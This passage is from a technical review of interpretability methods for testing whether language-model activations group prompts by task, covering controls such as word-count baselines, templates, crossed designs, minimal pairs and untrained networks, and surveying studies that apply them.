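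A sentence embedding is a vector for a whole text, produced by a separate model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. It is a more demanding baseline than word counts. If sentence embeddings produce the same hit rate as the activations, the grouping is not specific to the model under study. But a good sentence embedding may represent the task, since a request for a translation is part of a prompt's meaning. The activations could then match this baseline even if the model represented the task very clearly.

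### Length, final tokens and answer format

Prompt length alone can produce a hit rate significantly above chance. In the invented data set of 60 prompts, suppose three categories have long prompts and three have short ones, and each prompt's nearest neighbour is a random prompt of the same length. The expected hit rate is 9/29, or 31%, about twice the chance rate of 15.3%. That is 2.4 standard errors above chance, even with the largest standard error from the previous section, 6.6 points.

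To control for this, the experimenter sorts the prompts into bands by length and shuffles the category labels only within each band. In this example, the shuffled hit rates average 31%, so the observed rate no longer stands out. Narrower bands control length better but leave fewer ways to shuffle. If every band contains only one category, shuffling changes nothing, so no test is possible. The experimenter then has to write new prompts whose lengths overlap across categories.

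A prompt's final tokens matter most when the experimenter records activations at the last position. Wolfram and Schein gave their models random character strings and found that neighbouring strings shared their last few characters, so prompts that end in a digit may also group together just because of the digit. Ending every prompt with the same words, such as "Answer:", removes this difference at the last position. In chat models, the markers that close the user's turn already do this, although earlier tokens can still influence the last position through attention.

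The form of the expected answer is harder to equalise. The model uses the last token's activation to predict the next token, which is a digit after most arithmetic prompts and an ordinary word after most translation prompts. Arithmetic prompts may therefore be neighbours only because the model is about to produce a number. Yes-or-no questions, such as "Is 17 + 5 equal to 22?" and "Is 'pain' the French word for bread?", reduce this difference. The experimenter can then score the neighbour lists by correct answer as well as by category. If prompts whose answer is "yes" have mostly other "yes" prompts as neighbours, the activations at that position reflect the answer more than the task.

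### Searching only among other templates

The simplest way to control for shared wording is to exclude prompts with the same template when searching for a prompt's nearest neighbour. This lowers the chance rate in the invented data set from 15.3% to 9.1% (5/55).

To see what this achieves, add a template offset to the data set. All five prompts of a template share this vector, which has a squared length of 16 and is perpendicular to the other offsets. To keep the total at 200, reduce the squared length of the noise from 96 to 80 and spread it over 4,096 dimensions. The expected dot product is now

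- 120 between two prompts from the same template
- 104 between two prompts from the same category but different templates
- 100 between two prompts from different categories.

Random variation in these values has a standard deviation of 80/√4,096, or 1.25. The nearest neighbour therefore practically always comes from the prompt's own template, and the hit rate is 100%. It would also be 100% with no category offset at all. The restricted search distinguishes the two cases:

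| | All neighbours | Other templates only |
|---|---|---|
| With a category offset | 100% | about 99% |
| Without a category offset | 100% | about 9% |

The same restriction works for centroids. For each category, the experimenter averages the activations from one template, then assigns each prompt from the other template to the category with the nearest average.

Different templates can still share words. "Translate 'bread' into French" and "What is the French for 'bread'?" share "bread" and "French", and both differ in wording from any arithmetic prompt. The experimenter should therefore compute the TF-IDF hit rate with the same restriction. If it is still well above 9.1%, the templates are too similar for the restricted search to separate task from wording.

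### Crossing tasks with formats

In a crossed design, every task appears in every format. For example, six tasks could each be written as a question, a command, a multiple-choice item and a sentence to complete, with five prompts per combination, for a total of 120 prompts. Format then cannot predict the task, because every format contains the same number of prompts from each task.

The experimenter can then score the same neighbour lists by task and by format, and repeat the search with one of the two held apart:

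| Label that counts as a match | Candidates | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | All other prompts | 19/119 = 16.0% |
| Format | All other prompts | 29/119 = 24.4% |
| Task | Prompts in other formats | 15/90 = 16.7% |
| Format | Prompts for other tasks | 25/100 = 25.0% |

The third row is the best test of whether activations for the same task remain similar when the format differs. The last row tests whether activations for the same format remain similar across tasks. Both rates can be above chance, because activations can reflect both task and format.

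The study by Zhao and colleagues described earlier uses a crossed design to separate harmfulness from refusal. Chat models mostly refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so simply comparing the two kinds of instruction can't show which property the activations reflect. The study therefore also includes harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. With all four combinations, the comparison shows that activations at the end of the instruction mostly follow harmfulness, while those at the end of the closing markers mostly follow whether the model refuses.

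Zhao and colleagues could not assign instructions to these combinations, because the model's responses determine which instructions count as refused. Harmless instructions that a model refuses often contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about computer processes. Wording could therefore still account for some of the similarity between the exceptions and the averages.

Results from crossing are also harder to interpret when a format changes the task. Spelling a word requires producing its letters in order, while a multiple-choice item only requires recognising the right sequence. If the two versions then fail to group together, this may be because they are different tasks.

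McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used crossing on a larger scale. Their probe estimates from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B whether a text describes a high-stakes situation. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, the texts relied too heavily on particular words. They therefore had it invent pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations of similar length, and then write a text for each that was as similar as possible to the other. The texts varied in four ways:

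- language (English, French, German or Hindi)
- length (from about 20 to about 200 words)
- tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable)
- style (such as a question, a third-person statement or a prompt to a language model).

They also used a word-count classifier to remove texts whose label it could predict from words like "minor" or "trivial". When they trained the probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, varying properties such as language or length, none of the four properties had a significant effect on accuracy.

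On six other data sets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, the probe did far better than a TF-IDF classifier with the same training data. The probe therefore learned something that carries over to new kinds of text better than word counts do. Words may still be informative in the six data sets, though. McKenzie and colleagues had removed the texts that were easiest to classify by their words, and a word that matters in medical notes may never have occurred in the training texts. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the medical notes themselves might have done much better.

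### Rival labels for the same activations

When the experimenter can't write new prompts, the next best option is to score the neighbour lists by every other property that might explain them. Marsili and colleagues did this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Using Euclidean distance between full activation vectors, they found that the neighbours of text tokens matched better by part of speech than by data set, while the neighbours of image patches matched better by data set than by colour or position.

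The text data sets covered subjects including medicine, law and mathematics, so they would have been reasonable prompt categories. A researcher who scored the neighbours only by data set might have reported that the model organises text by subject, and would have missed the better fit with part of speech. The hit rates are comparable because every labelling had 12 categories of equal size and therefore the same chance rate.

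The image patches came from data sets such as microscope slides, charts and photographs of flowers. Marsili and colleagues conclude that colour and position do not explain why these patches group by subject. This comparison has two weaknesses. First, microscope slides and bar charts also differ in texture, sharpness and the amount of printed text, and any of these could produce the same neighbours. Second, average colour varies continuously, so dividing it into 12 categories puts some nearly identical colours in different categories. Neighbours that match closely in colour can then count as misses, which doesn't happen when the categories are data sets.

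They then ruled out the data set as an explanation by using a single collection of photographs, TinyImageNet, with 200 classes of objects and 100 images per class. For every pair of classes, they measured how many experts both regularly used. The overlap fell as the classes became less related in meaning, with a correlation of −0.38 across all 19,900 pairs, so distance in meaning accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap. Some of that 14% probably comes from appearance, since most related objects, such as trains and freight cars, also look alike. However, some related classes that look quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, still used similar experts.

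### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the part that determines the category, such as "Translate 'bread'" and "Spell 'bread'". Both have the same length, ending and content word, so none of these can explain a difference between their activations.

The hit rate is a poor measure for minimal pairs, because each prompt's nearest neighbour is often its own partner, which belongs to the other category. A better test subtracts the activations of the two prompts in each pair and compares the differences across pairs. Subtraction removes the common mean and the effect of the content word. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, translation prompts lie at a height of 0 and spelling prompts at 9. All three differences are (0, 9), so the cosine between any two of them is 1, although the hit rate is zero.

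Consistent differences can still come from wording. If every pair replaces "translate" with "spell", the differences point in the same direction from the input embeddings onwards because the same two words differ each time. The experimenter should phrase each task in several ways and compare differences only between pairs with different phrasings.

A related method compares the effects of wording and meaning directly. For the word "torch", the experimenter checks whether the activation is closer to that of "flashlight", which has nearly the same meaning, or "touch", which has nearly the same spelling. For prompt categories, the experimenter compares a prompt with a reworded version of the same task and with a different task in nearly the same words. If the prompt is closer to the different task, wording influences the distance more than the task does. The task may still have some influence,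 which the restricted neighbour search can detect.

### Networks with random weights

The untrained baseline runs the same prompts through a network of the same architecture with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations are not random with respect to the prompts. Suppose that each token v in the vocabulary has a random vector r(v) of length 1, and that n(i, v) is the number of times v occurs in prompt i. Adding up the vectors of the prompt's tokens gives

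z(i) = sum over v of n(i, v) × r(v).

The dot product of two prompts is then

z(i) · z(j) = sum over v of n(i, v) × n(j, v), plus terms that contain r(u) · r(v) for different tokens.

In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 have a typical dot product of about ±0.016 (1/√4,096), so the terms from pairs of different tokens mostly cancel, leaving the number of shared tokens. The input layer of an untrained language model therefore works as a word-count baseline, without the added weight that TF-IDF gives to rare words. Later layers transform these vectors, but random weights tend to keep similar inputs similar.

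Researchers sometimes compare results from random networks to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and analysed the recording with standard methods. When they did not correct for the thousands of locations tested, some locations appeared to respond to the photographs. Similarly, if an analysis finds category structure in a network that has learned nothing, finding the same structure in a trained network is not evidence of learning.

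The comparison is inexact because the salmon's apparent responses were noise and disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, whereas a random network may show real category structure that comes from the prompts. In that case, more data would make the result more significant. It is therefore more useful to measure how far the trained network exceeds the untrained one than to test whether the untrained one differs from chance.

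### A study of word meaning with an untrained network

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) used most of these controls together in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They asked whether networks trained only on images place written words with related meanings close together. These networks are transformers, like language models. Several were trained without captions or labels, so they could have learned about words only from text that happened to appear in the images.

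The main test used 384 nouns in six categories (animals, devices, food, people, plants and structures) and 192 brand names from six industries, with one vector per word.

1. Draw the word on 96 photographs that contain no text, using the same font, colour and position for every word on a given photograph.
2. Make a control image for each picture by replacing the letters with a scrambled patch of the same size.
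3. Subtract the network's final-layer vector for the control image from its vector for the word.
4. Average the differences over the 96 photographs.
5. Subtract the average over the whole vocabulary of 1,561 words, names and invented words.

The fixed layout keeps typography from making some words look more alike than others. The last step removes a large common mean, which made up 27% to 93% of the average squared length before centring, depending on the network.

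They then controlled for spelling by sorting the words into four groups according to the letter sequences they contain. Each group has 16 nouns from every category, so a word's group can't predict its category. In the permutation tests, they sorted the words into three bands by length and shuffled the category labels only within each band.

The study reports two measures of grouping. One is the hit rate for ten neighbours, with a chance rate of 63/383, or 16.4%, for nouns. The other is nearest-centroid accuracy on held-out words. For that measure, the researchers computed each category's centroid from half of its words and assigned the other half to the nearest centroid, with a chance rate of 16.7%. These are some of the results for nouns:

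| Network | Hit rate | p-value | Held-out centroid accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B (images only) | 30.8% | 0.0005 | 39.6% | 0.0005 |
| DINOv3-H (images only) | 26.9% | 0.0005 | 36.5% | 0.0005 |
| CLIP-B (images with captions) | 29.7% | 0.0005 | 47.4% | 0.0005 |
| DINOv3-B (images only) | 19.4% | 0.0010 | 21.4% | 0.16 |
| DINOv2-G (images only) | 18.1% | 0.070 | 27.1% | 0.009 |
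| ViT-B (untrained) | 18.3% | 0.039 | 18.2% | 0.73 |

The untrained network's hit rate is significantly above chance despite the controls for length and typography. The same happened with brands (18.3%, p = 0.041), possibly because balancing the spelling groups doesn't remove every link between spelling and category. For example, many English nouns for people end in "-er", and words with the same ending share part of their image. These results could also be due to chance, because the p-values are not corrected for the number of tests. Four measures for each of 14 networks make 56 tests, of which about three would fall below 0.05 even if no network had any structure.

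The smaller trained network, DINOv3-B, has a hit rate only 1.1 percentage points above the untrained network's, less than one standard error of the difference. For DINOv3-7B the gap is 12.5 points, more than five standard errors. Without the untrained baseline, DINOv3-B's p-value of 0.001 would normally count as strong evidence that it groups nouns by meaning. Gjølbye and colleagues count a result as evidence of learning only if it exceeds the untrained network's by more than two standard errors. When they repeated the search with neighbours drawn only from a noun's own spelling group, the two largest DINOv3 networks still had higher hit rates than the untrained one.

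The held-out centroids gave no significant result for the untrained network with either nouns or brands. A few pairs of similar-looking words can raise the hit rate without giving their category a common direction, in which case a centroid computed from half the words doesn't help classify the other half. Held-out centroids are therefore a useful second measure, but they aren't infallible, since DINOv2-G was significant on held-out centroids but not on the hit rate.

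Other tests in the study show how strongly appearance affects the distances. For pairs of words that differ by one letter, the untrained network placed one among the other's ten nearest neighbours 33% of the time, against 0.6% by chance. In a comparison of synonyms with similarly spelled words, such as "flashlight" and "touch" for "torch", the synonym was closer in only 17 of 150 cases for DINOv3-7B, but in 118 to 124 cases for models trained on text. But both large DINOv3 networks had the capital among the ten nearest words for 60% of countries, compared with 1.7% for the untrained network, and similar spelling can hardly explain that. The DINOv3 networks do reflect meaning, but appearance has more influence on which words are closest.

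The untrained baseline in this study has two limitations. The researchers compared all 13 trained networks with the same untrained ViT-B, although several are much larger, so differences in size and architecture could account for part of the gap. Their standard errors also cover variation between words but not between random initializations. Comparing each trained network with several untrained copies of its own architecture would address both.

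### A judge that sees only the text

Another text baseline is a second language model that reads the texts and guesses each one's category. It can recognise structure and style that word counts miss. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, shows what happened to one result when its author added this baseline.

The author instructed a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write about various topics in five ways, and trained a classifier to recognise the instruction from the model's internal state, including attention patterns, stored attention data and summaries of the activations. In the second of three runs, the five ways included "structured", "compressed" and "pedagogical". The classifier was right 93% of the time in that run, but Claude Opus 4.6 was right 91% of the time after seeing only the finished texts. The author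 concluded that formatting and structure had made the task easy.

For the third run, the author chose five styles of reasoning (linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive and dialectical) and required flowing prose in all of them. The model wrote about every topic in every style, and the author tested the classifier only on topics that were not in its training data. Accuracy fell to about 70%, compared with 20% by chance, and the TF-IDF baseline scored within two percentage points of the classifier.

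The averages were similar, but the results for individual styles differed widely. TF-IDF recognised 95% of the contrastive texts, mainly from expressions such as "however" and "in contrast", while the internal classifier recognised 60%. For the Socratic texts, the internal classifier reached about 65%, TF-IDF 45% and the judge 28%. The author takes the Socratic result as evidence of a signal that can't be found in the text. But the percentages suggest there were only about 20 texts per style, so the classifier probably got just four more right than TF-IDF. The author also singled out the Socratic style because the classifier's lead was largest there, so some of that lead is probably luck.

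In a follow-up, the author trained a small neural network to separate the styles, once with the most useful internal features and once with each kind of text feature. Accuracy on new topics was 78% for the internal features, 48% for sentence embeddings and 14% for TF-IDF. The author takes this as confirmation that the internal features are independent of the text, but TF-IDF had reached about 68% with the simpler classifier, so the texts contained more information than the 14% suggests. The author also reports that TF-IDF accuracy was 86 points lower on the test set than in training, so the network had memorised the training texts. A text baseline should use whichever method works best for text, even if a different method works best for activations.

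In another control useful for prompt categories, the post's author gave the model a Socratic instruction and then an instruction to write in the linear style, and the model wrote linear texts. If the classifier had only detected the Socratic instruction in the model's stored data, it should have been able to tell these texts from ordinary linear ones, but its accuracy was 50%, which is chance. This suggests that the internal features reflected how the model was writing rather than which instruction it had received, although the finished texts differed in the same way.

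### When wording is part of the task

Correcting for a text baseline can also remove differences that belong to the task itself. Arithmetic prompts can hardly avoid numbers or number words, and contrastive texts use phrases such as "in contrast" to mark the contrast. When a task calls for particular wording, a high TF-IDF score is expected however the model represents the task.

If text and activations give the same hit rate, the activations may therefore reflect only the words, or they may represent the task itself, which the model recognised from the words. Either would produce the same neighbours for ordinary prompts, so the hit rate is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond wording, but it does not rule it out.

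A high text baseline also leaves a probe little room to do better. In the sycophancy study, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual answers. Because AUC can't exceed 1, a probe could have beaten TF-IDF by at most 0.03, whatever the activations contained. Harder prompts would be more informative.

Subtracting the influence of wording from the activations can also remove differences in how the network represents the tasks. Suppose an experimenter fits a linear model that predicts each activation from the prompt's word counts, then measures the hit rate on the residuals. If every arithmetic prompt contains a plus sign and no other prompt does, the linear model can reproduce the entire difference between arithmetic and the other categories. Subtracting its predictions then lowers the hit rate, even if the network represents arithmetic as a task.

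A hit rate above the TF-IDF baseline shows only that the neighbours depend on something other than which words occur. That could still be the form of the prompt. TF-IDF ignores word order, so it gives "Is it wrong to lie?" and "It is wrong to lie" nearly the same vector, whereas activations may separate the question from the statement.

When the usual wording can vary, the experimenter can test directly whether activations cluster by task or by wording. "What is 17 + 5?" and "Ann has seventeen apples and buys five more. How many does she have?" require the same addition but share almost no words. "The bus on route 17 + 5 others were late" contains the same symbols as the first prompt but requires no calculation. If the first prompt's activation is closer to that of the apple story than to that of the bus sentence, shared symbols can't be the reason. Many such sets of prompts, with the expected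 answer and the final tokens held constant, would be better evidence about arithmetic than a larger number of ordinary sums.

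## What studies of language models have found

The studies in this section differ in what they count as a category, which activation they record and which statistic they compute, so their main results can't be ranked against each other. None applies all the controls from the previous section, but most rule out at least one alternative explanation.

### Clusters that form during training

Wu and Varshney trained a small transformer (six layers, 23 million parameters) from scratch so they could follow the clustering from the first step of training. They invented 50 tasks, each a lookup table that assigns outputs to five input symbols. Each task's instructions were strings of symbols generated from one to six patterns of its own, which served as templates. The model read an instruction and an input symbol and predicted the output. All tasks drew on the same 25 symbols, so the input alone rarely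 identified the task.

In one study, researchers recorded the activation at the input symbol, the last token before the answer. They used k-means to group the prompts by these activations, then compared the groups with the tasks. Agreement rose throughout training and tended to be higher in later layers. On a sample of the training prompts, the F1 score, which is 1 when groups and tasks match perfectly, passed 0.9 late in training. The model reached its best accuracy on new instructions at epoch 51, but the clustering persisted and improved long after that. Versions of the model with much shorter and longer activation vectors showed similar trends.

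The share of new prompts' nearest training prompts that had the same task also rose steeply during training. With 50 tasks, random neighbours would match only about 2% to 3% of the time. But the new instructions came from the same patterns as the training instructions, so a prompt's neighbours may simply have come from its own pattern. Counting only neighbours from the task's other patterns would rule this out.

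One of the experiment's two controls is the embedding layer, where the agreement between groups and tasks barely changed during training. This shows that the input symbol alone does not produce the clusters. The control can't rule out that the wording of the instruction produces them, because the embedding of the last token doesn't contain that wording.

The second control tests the effect of wording. Wu and Varshney changed one word in some training instructions and assigned the edited versions to a new task, with the same inputs but different outputs. Instructions that differed by only that word mostly fell into different groups, while instructions from different patterns of the same task mostly fell into the same group. Similarity of wording can't explain both results. But the check covers only prompts from the training set, and the model had been trained to answer the edited prompts differently.

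Wu and Varshney's use of t-SNE weakens their evidence for separate groups. Before running k-means, they sometimes compressed the activations to three dimensions with this method, which arranges points so that close neighbours stay close. It doesn't preserve larger distances, and it can break a continuous cloud into clumps. A high F1 score after t-SNE is therefore evidence about neighbourhoods, much like a hit rate, but little evidence of gaps between groups in the original activations. They also used t-SNE only when it improved the clustering, so some scores are the better of two attempts.

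### The same analysis on pretrained models

Wu and Varshney then applied this analysis to five pretrained models. They took 16 simple tasks, such as translating a French word into English or naming a country's capital, and had ChatGPT reword each task description 50 times. Each of the 8,800 prompts combined a description with a single input word. In this part of the study, the "task" label is one of three broad categories: translation, linguistic tasks (such as forming plurals) and knowledge. For LLaMA-7B, the groups matched these categories with an F1 score of 0.959 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.872. The index was 0.855 for LLaMA-13B and between 0.70 and 0.76 for the other three models.

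The scores for other labels show what else the same activations reflect. These are the results for LLaMA-7B:

| Label | Number of groups | F1 | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 3 | 0.959 | 0.872 |
| Specific task | 16 | 0.571 | 0.438 |
| Specific task and input word | more than 100 | 0.940 | 0.903 |

The activations match the broad categories well but the 16 specific tasks much less well. The match is best, by the adjusted Rand index, when the label includes the input word, which is unsurprising because the recorded token is the input word.

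The input word may also explain much of the match with the broad categories. Knowledge prompts end in the names of places and people, linguistic prompts end in English adjectives, nouns or verbs, and half of the translation tasks end in a French, Spanish or Italian word. Scores from the embedding layer would show how well the last word alone separates the three categories. For the pretrained models, the paper reports only the layer with the best F1 score, so it lacks this baseline and a profile across layers.

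### Subjects in early layers, answers in later ones

Valeriani and colleagues measured the hit rate at every layer, mainly in models of proteins and images. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of distant relatives with a similar structure. They excluded neighbours from the same family, which contains the closest relatives, just as a prompt experiment can exclude neighbours from the same template. The hit rate rose through the early layers to about 80%, stayed there for much of the network, and fell to about 40% in the last hidden layer. For images from 300 classes, the hit rate peaked about 40% of the way through the network, at 15% in the smallest model and 35% in the largest. The chance rate was 0.3%.

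In preliminary results from Llama-2-70B, a sentence's nearest neighbours most often shared its sentiment about 30% of the way through the network. Sentences with the same sentiment often share words of praise or criticism, so this result needs to be compared with a baseline computed from the text alone.

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues examined how the groups in a model's activations change when it learns a task in different ways. They gave six Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and recorded the last token's activation. Each model received the questions both alone and after one, two or five solved examples (few-shot prompting). They also fine-tuned each model, training it further on similar questions, and gave it the questions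 without examples.

They used a clustering algorithm rather than a hit rate. It searches for regions where the points are denser than in the surroundings and determines the number of groups from the data, so it tests for separate groups.

Without examples, the groups matched the subjects poorly, with an adjusted Rand index below 0.27 at every layer. With five examples, the index reached 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B, always in the first few layers. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, more than 80% of the members came from one subject in 75 of the 77 groups.

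The picture changed abruptly in the middle of the network. In Llama-3-8B with few-shot prompting, the number of groups fell from between 60 and 70 in the first half to between 10 and 20 after layer 16. In the fine-tuned models, the remaining groups began to match the answer letters A to D. The adjusted Rand index for the letters looks low, but the labels appear to be the correct answers, and the models often choose a wrong one. The last column gives the value that would result if the groups matched the letters chosen by the model exactly and its errors were spread evenly over the other letters:

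| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Adjusted Rand index for letters | Value for a perfect match with the chosen letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | about 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79% | about 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | about 0.20 | 0.22 |

On this reading, the fine-tuned models group the questions almost entirely by the answer they are about to give. With few-shot prompting, the index stayed below 0.05 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, although Llama-3-8B answered about as accurately as its fine-tuned version. In Llama-3-70B, the index with few-shot prompting was 0.35 to 0.40, close to that of the fine-tuned model. Models with similar accuracy can therefore group the questions very differently, at least among the smaller models.

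Doimo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly rearranged the second half of the network. They compared each question's nearest neighbours at each layer before and after fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the share of neighbours in common fell from about 50% at layer 13 to about 30% at layer 17.

The early match with subjects may be explained more simply by repeated text in the prompts. The solved examples came from a set with only five per subject. If the examples always concerned the same subject as the question, as is usual for MMLU, every five-example prompt on anatomy contained the same five anatomy questions and shared roughly five sixths of its text with the other anatomy prompts. Attention could copy information from this shared text into the last token's activations within a few layers, which would fit both the early peak and the increase with the number of examples.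 Using examples from unrelated subjects would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the repeated text.

Related subjects also formed larger groupings, such as medicine with biology, or mathematics with physics and chemistry. Repeated text can't directly explain these groupings, but shared vocabulary could. The match with answer letters is harder to attribute to wording, because questions on all subjects can have the same correct letter.

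### Scientific topics and text genres

Studies that train classifiers on activations mostly find that categories become easier to tell apart in later layers. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, from GPT-2 to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, on abstracts from six scientific topics, including physics, statistics and computer science. At each layer, they tested whether a flat boundary could separate the last-token activations for each of the 15 pairs of topics. Average accuracy rose with depth and came close to 100% in the final layers. The pair that usually remained inseparable was computer science and electrical engineering.

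In the Gemma and Mistral models, separability went up and down between successive layers rather than rising steadily. Gemma alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens, and Saglam and colleagues report that the topics separated better in the whole-text layers. A difference in separability between two neighbouring layers can therefore come from the architecture.

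Saglam and colleagues excluded two topics with fewer than 4,000 abstracts, because even random labels are separable when there are too few points. That limit may be too low. Randomly labelled points are more likely than not to be separable until there are about twice as many points as coordinates, which is 10,240 points for the largest model's vectors. Two topics with 5,000 abstracts each would have only 10,000 points between them. If accuracy was measured on the same abstracts used to fit the boundary, part of the improvement with model size could come from longer vectors. Vector length would not explain the improvement with depth, because all layers of a model have vectors of the same length.

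Saglam and colleagues tested the role of technical vocabulary by masking the rarest words in the abstracts, then progressively more common ones. At the final layer of two models, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, while the other pairs stayed highly separable up to a threshold of 50% to 60%. A few specialist terms therefore cannot account for the result, but the remaining words may still differ between topics. Training a word-count classifier on the masked abstracts would measure that difference.

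In another test, they gave several chat models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. The two versions were separable more consistently than the scientific topics, although they differed by only about 15 tokens. The researchers suggest that the model may prepare a different kind of answer after this instruction. But the result could also come from the added sentence itself, since it appears in every prompt of one set and in none of the other.

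Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, tested whether classifiers could predict a text's genre from Mistral-7B's activations. Their first data set contains passages written by an instruction-tuned version of the model and labelled as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. The second contains web texts in eight genres, such as news reports, opinion pieces and personal blogs. They averaged the activations over each text's tokens and trained several standard classifiers on four fifths of the texts. The best F1 score on the remaining fifth, with each genre weighted equally, was 0.98 for the first data set and 0.71 for the second. Scores increased with layer depth in both data sets.

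The same classifiers scored lower on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. Training therefore made genre easier to read from the activations, and the architecture alone does not explain the scores. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the comparison also rules out spurious correlations. But a trained network represents words better than a random one does, so its classifiers could still rely on vocabulary. Code, for example, is easy to recognise from its symbols. In the first data set, several passages often came from one generated text. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, the classifiers could also have recognised a story's characters or subject.

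### Sensitivity to preprocessing

Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* tests how much a detailed layer profile depends on how the activations are scaled. The study uses 215 prompts in 16 task categories, about 13 per category, and trains 128 linear probes, one for each layer of four instruction-tuned models. The probes could identify some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. The broad division into early, middle and late categories was similar across the models.

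The exact order was much less stable. By default, the study standardises every coordinate. Bouwens repeated the analysis with other scalings and compared the resulting ranking with the default one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

- with raw activations, the correlation was 0.287
- with every activation scaled to length 1, it was 0.101.

For a ranking of 16 categories, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two values compare such rankings, both are too low to show that the order stays the same when the scaling changes. A reader who saw the ranking under only one scaling could easily mistake its order for a property of the model.

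The scaling matters because most probes include a penalty that keeps their weights small. A coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to affect the prediction, so in raw activations the probe relies more on the largest coordinates. Standardising removes that advantage. With thousands of coordinates and 13 prompts per category, many boundaries fit the training prompts equally well, so the penalty determines which one the probe learns. Scaling each activation to length 1 has a different effect, which is to discard any information in the length.

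The number of categories also limits comparisons between models. Bouwens calculates that with 16 categories, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two models' rankings only if the true correlation is about 0.65 or higher. More prompts per category would make each ranking more precise but wouldn't change this figure, which depends on the number of categories. The paper therefore draws conclusions only about broad phases.

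### Agreement with human categories

Categories of single words avoid several problems with prompt categories, because every word can appear in the same sentence. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) placed words such as "hawk" and "penguin" in the sentence "This is a …" and averaged the activation over each word's tokens. The categories, such as birds, came from classic psychology experiments in which people also rated how typical each member was. The researchers grouped the words by cosine similarity and compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

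Bolik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a more interpretable representation would match people's categories better. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of active features, many of which seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. They counted two words as similar if both activated many of the same features. In Gemma 3 270M, their main model, the best grouping from these features agreed less well with the human categories than the best grouping from the ordinary vectors.

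The match also did not extend to how typical each member is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the similarity between the model's features for "bird" and for each bird was almost unrelated to human typicality ratings. Earlier work by Shani and colleagues, which this study extends, had also found a broad match with human categories and a weak match with typicality, using ordinary activations. A word close to the centre of its category in activation space is therefore not necessarily one that people consider a good example.

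Using a fixed sentence rules out length, format and surrounding words as explanations for the clustering, except that words can differ in token count. Shani and colleagues also found the categories in the input embeddings, so the model has much of this information before the first layer, and the result does not show that the layers create the categories. In Wu and Varshney's small transformer, by contrast, the task depended on an instruction that the last token's embedding could not contain, so clustering had to increase with depth for the model to succeed.

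### Groups based on internal connections

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates, for each prompt, how much every connection between attention heads and MLPs contributes to the output. It then groups the prompts by applying k-means to these estimates, which are closer to the model's computation than activations are. In mixtures of different tasks, every group it found contained prompts from only one task.

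The study then compares its groups with a baseline that divides the prompts at random. For each group, it looks for a circuit, a small set of connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour on the group's prompts. In a mixture of name completion and sequence completion in GPT-2, each group's circuit reproduced the behaviour well on its own task and hardly at all on the other. When the researchers divided the prompts at random, every circuit worked on both tasks, so splitting the data alone is not enough to produce task-specific circuits. The random baseline doesn't rule out that splitting by length or word counts would be enough, since the two tasks look quite different as text.

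Within a single task, the results were weaker. The researchers wrote variants of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked for the other. The method put the two variants into largely separate groups in all seven, and in four the groups' circuits also showed a clear division between the variants. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. In the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit worked for both variants, the method's groups were not consistently more structured than random ones. The researchers set the number of groups to the number of variants because the automatic method found too many groups.

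### Why the layer profiles differ

The studies that report results by depth disagree about where category structure is clearest:

| Study and label | Statistic | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Varshney, synthetic task | Match with k-means groups | Tends to rise through all six layers |
| Valeriani and colleagues, protein superfamily | Hit rate | Rises to 80%, falls to 40% at the end |
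| Valeriani and colleagues, sentiment | Hit rate | Highest at 30% of the depth |
| Doimo and colleagues, subject | Match with dense regions | Highest in the first few layers with five examples |
| Doimo and colleagues, answer letter after fine-tuning | Match with dense regions | Rises sharply in the middle |
| Saglam and colleagues, scientific topic | Linear separability | Rises towards the final layers |
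| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, genre | Classifier F1 | Rises with depth |
| Bouwens, task category | Linear probe accuracy | Varies by category, falls late in Mistral-7B |

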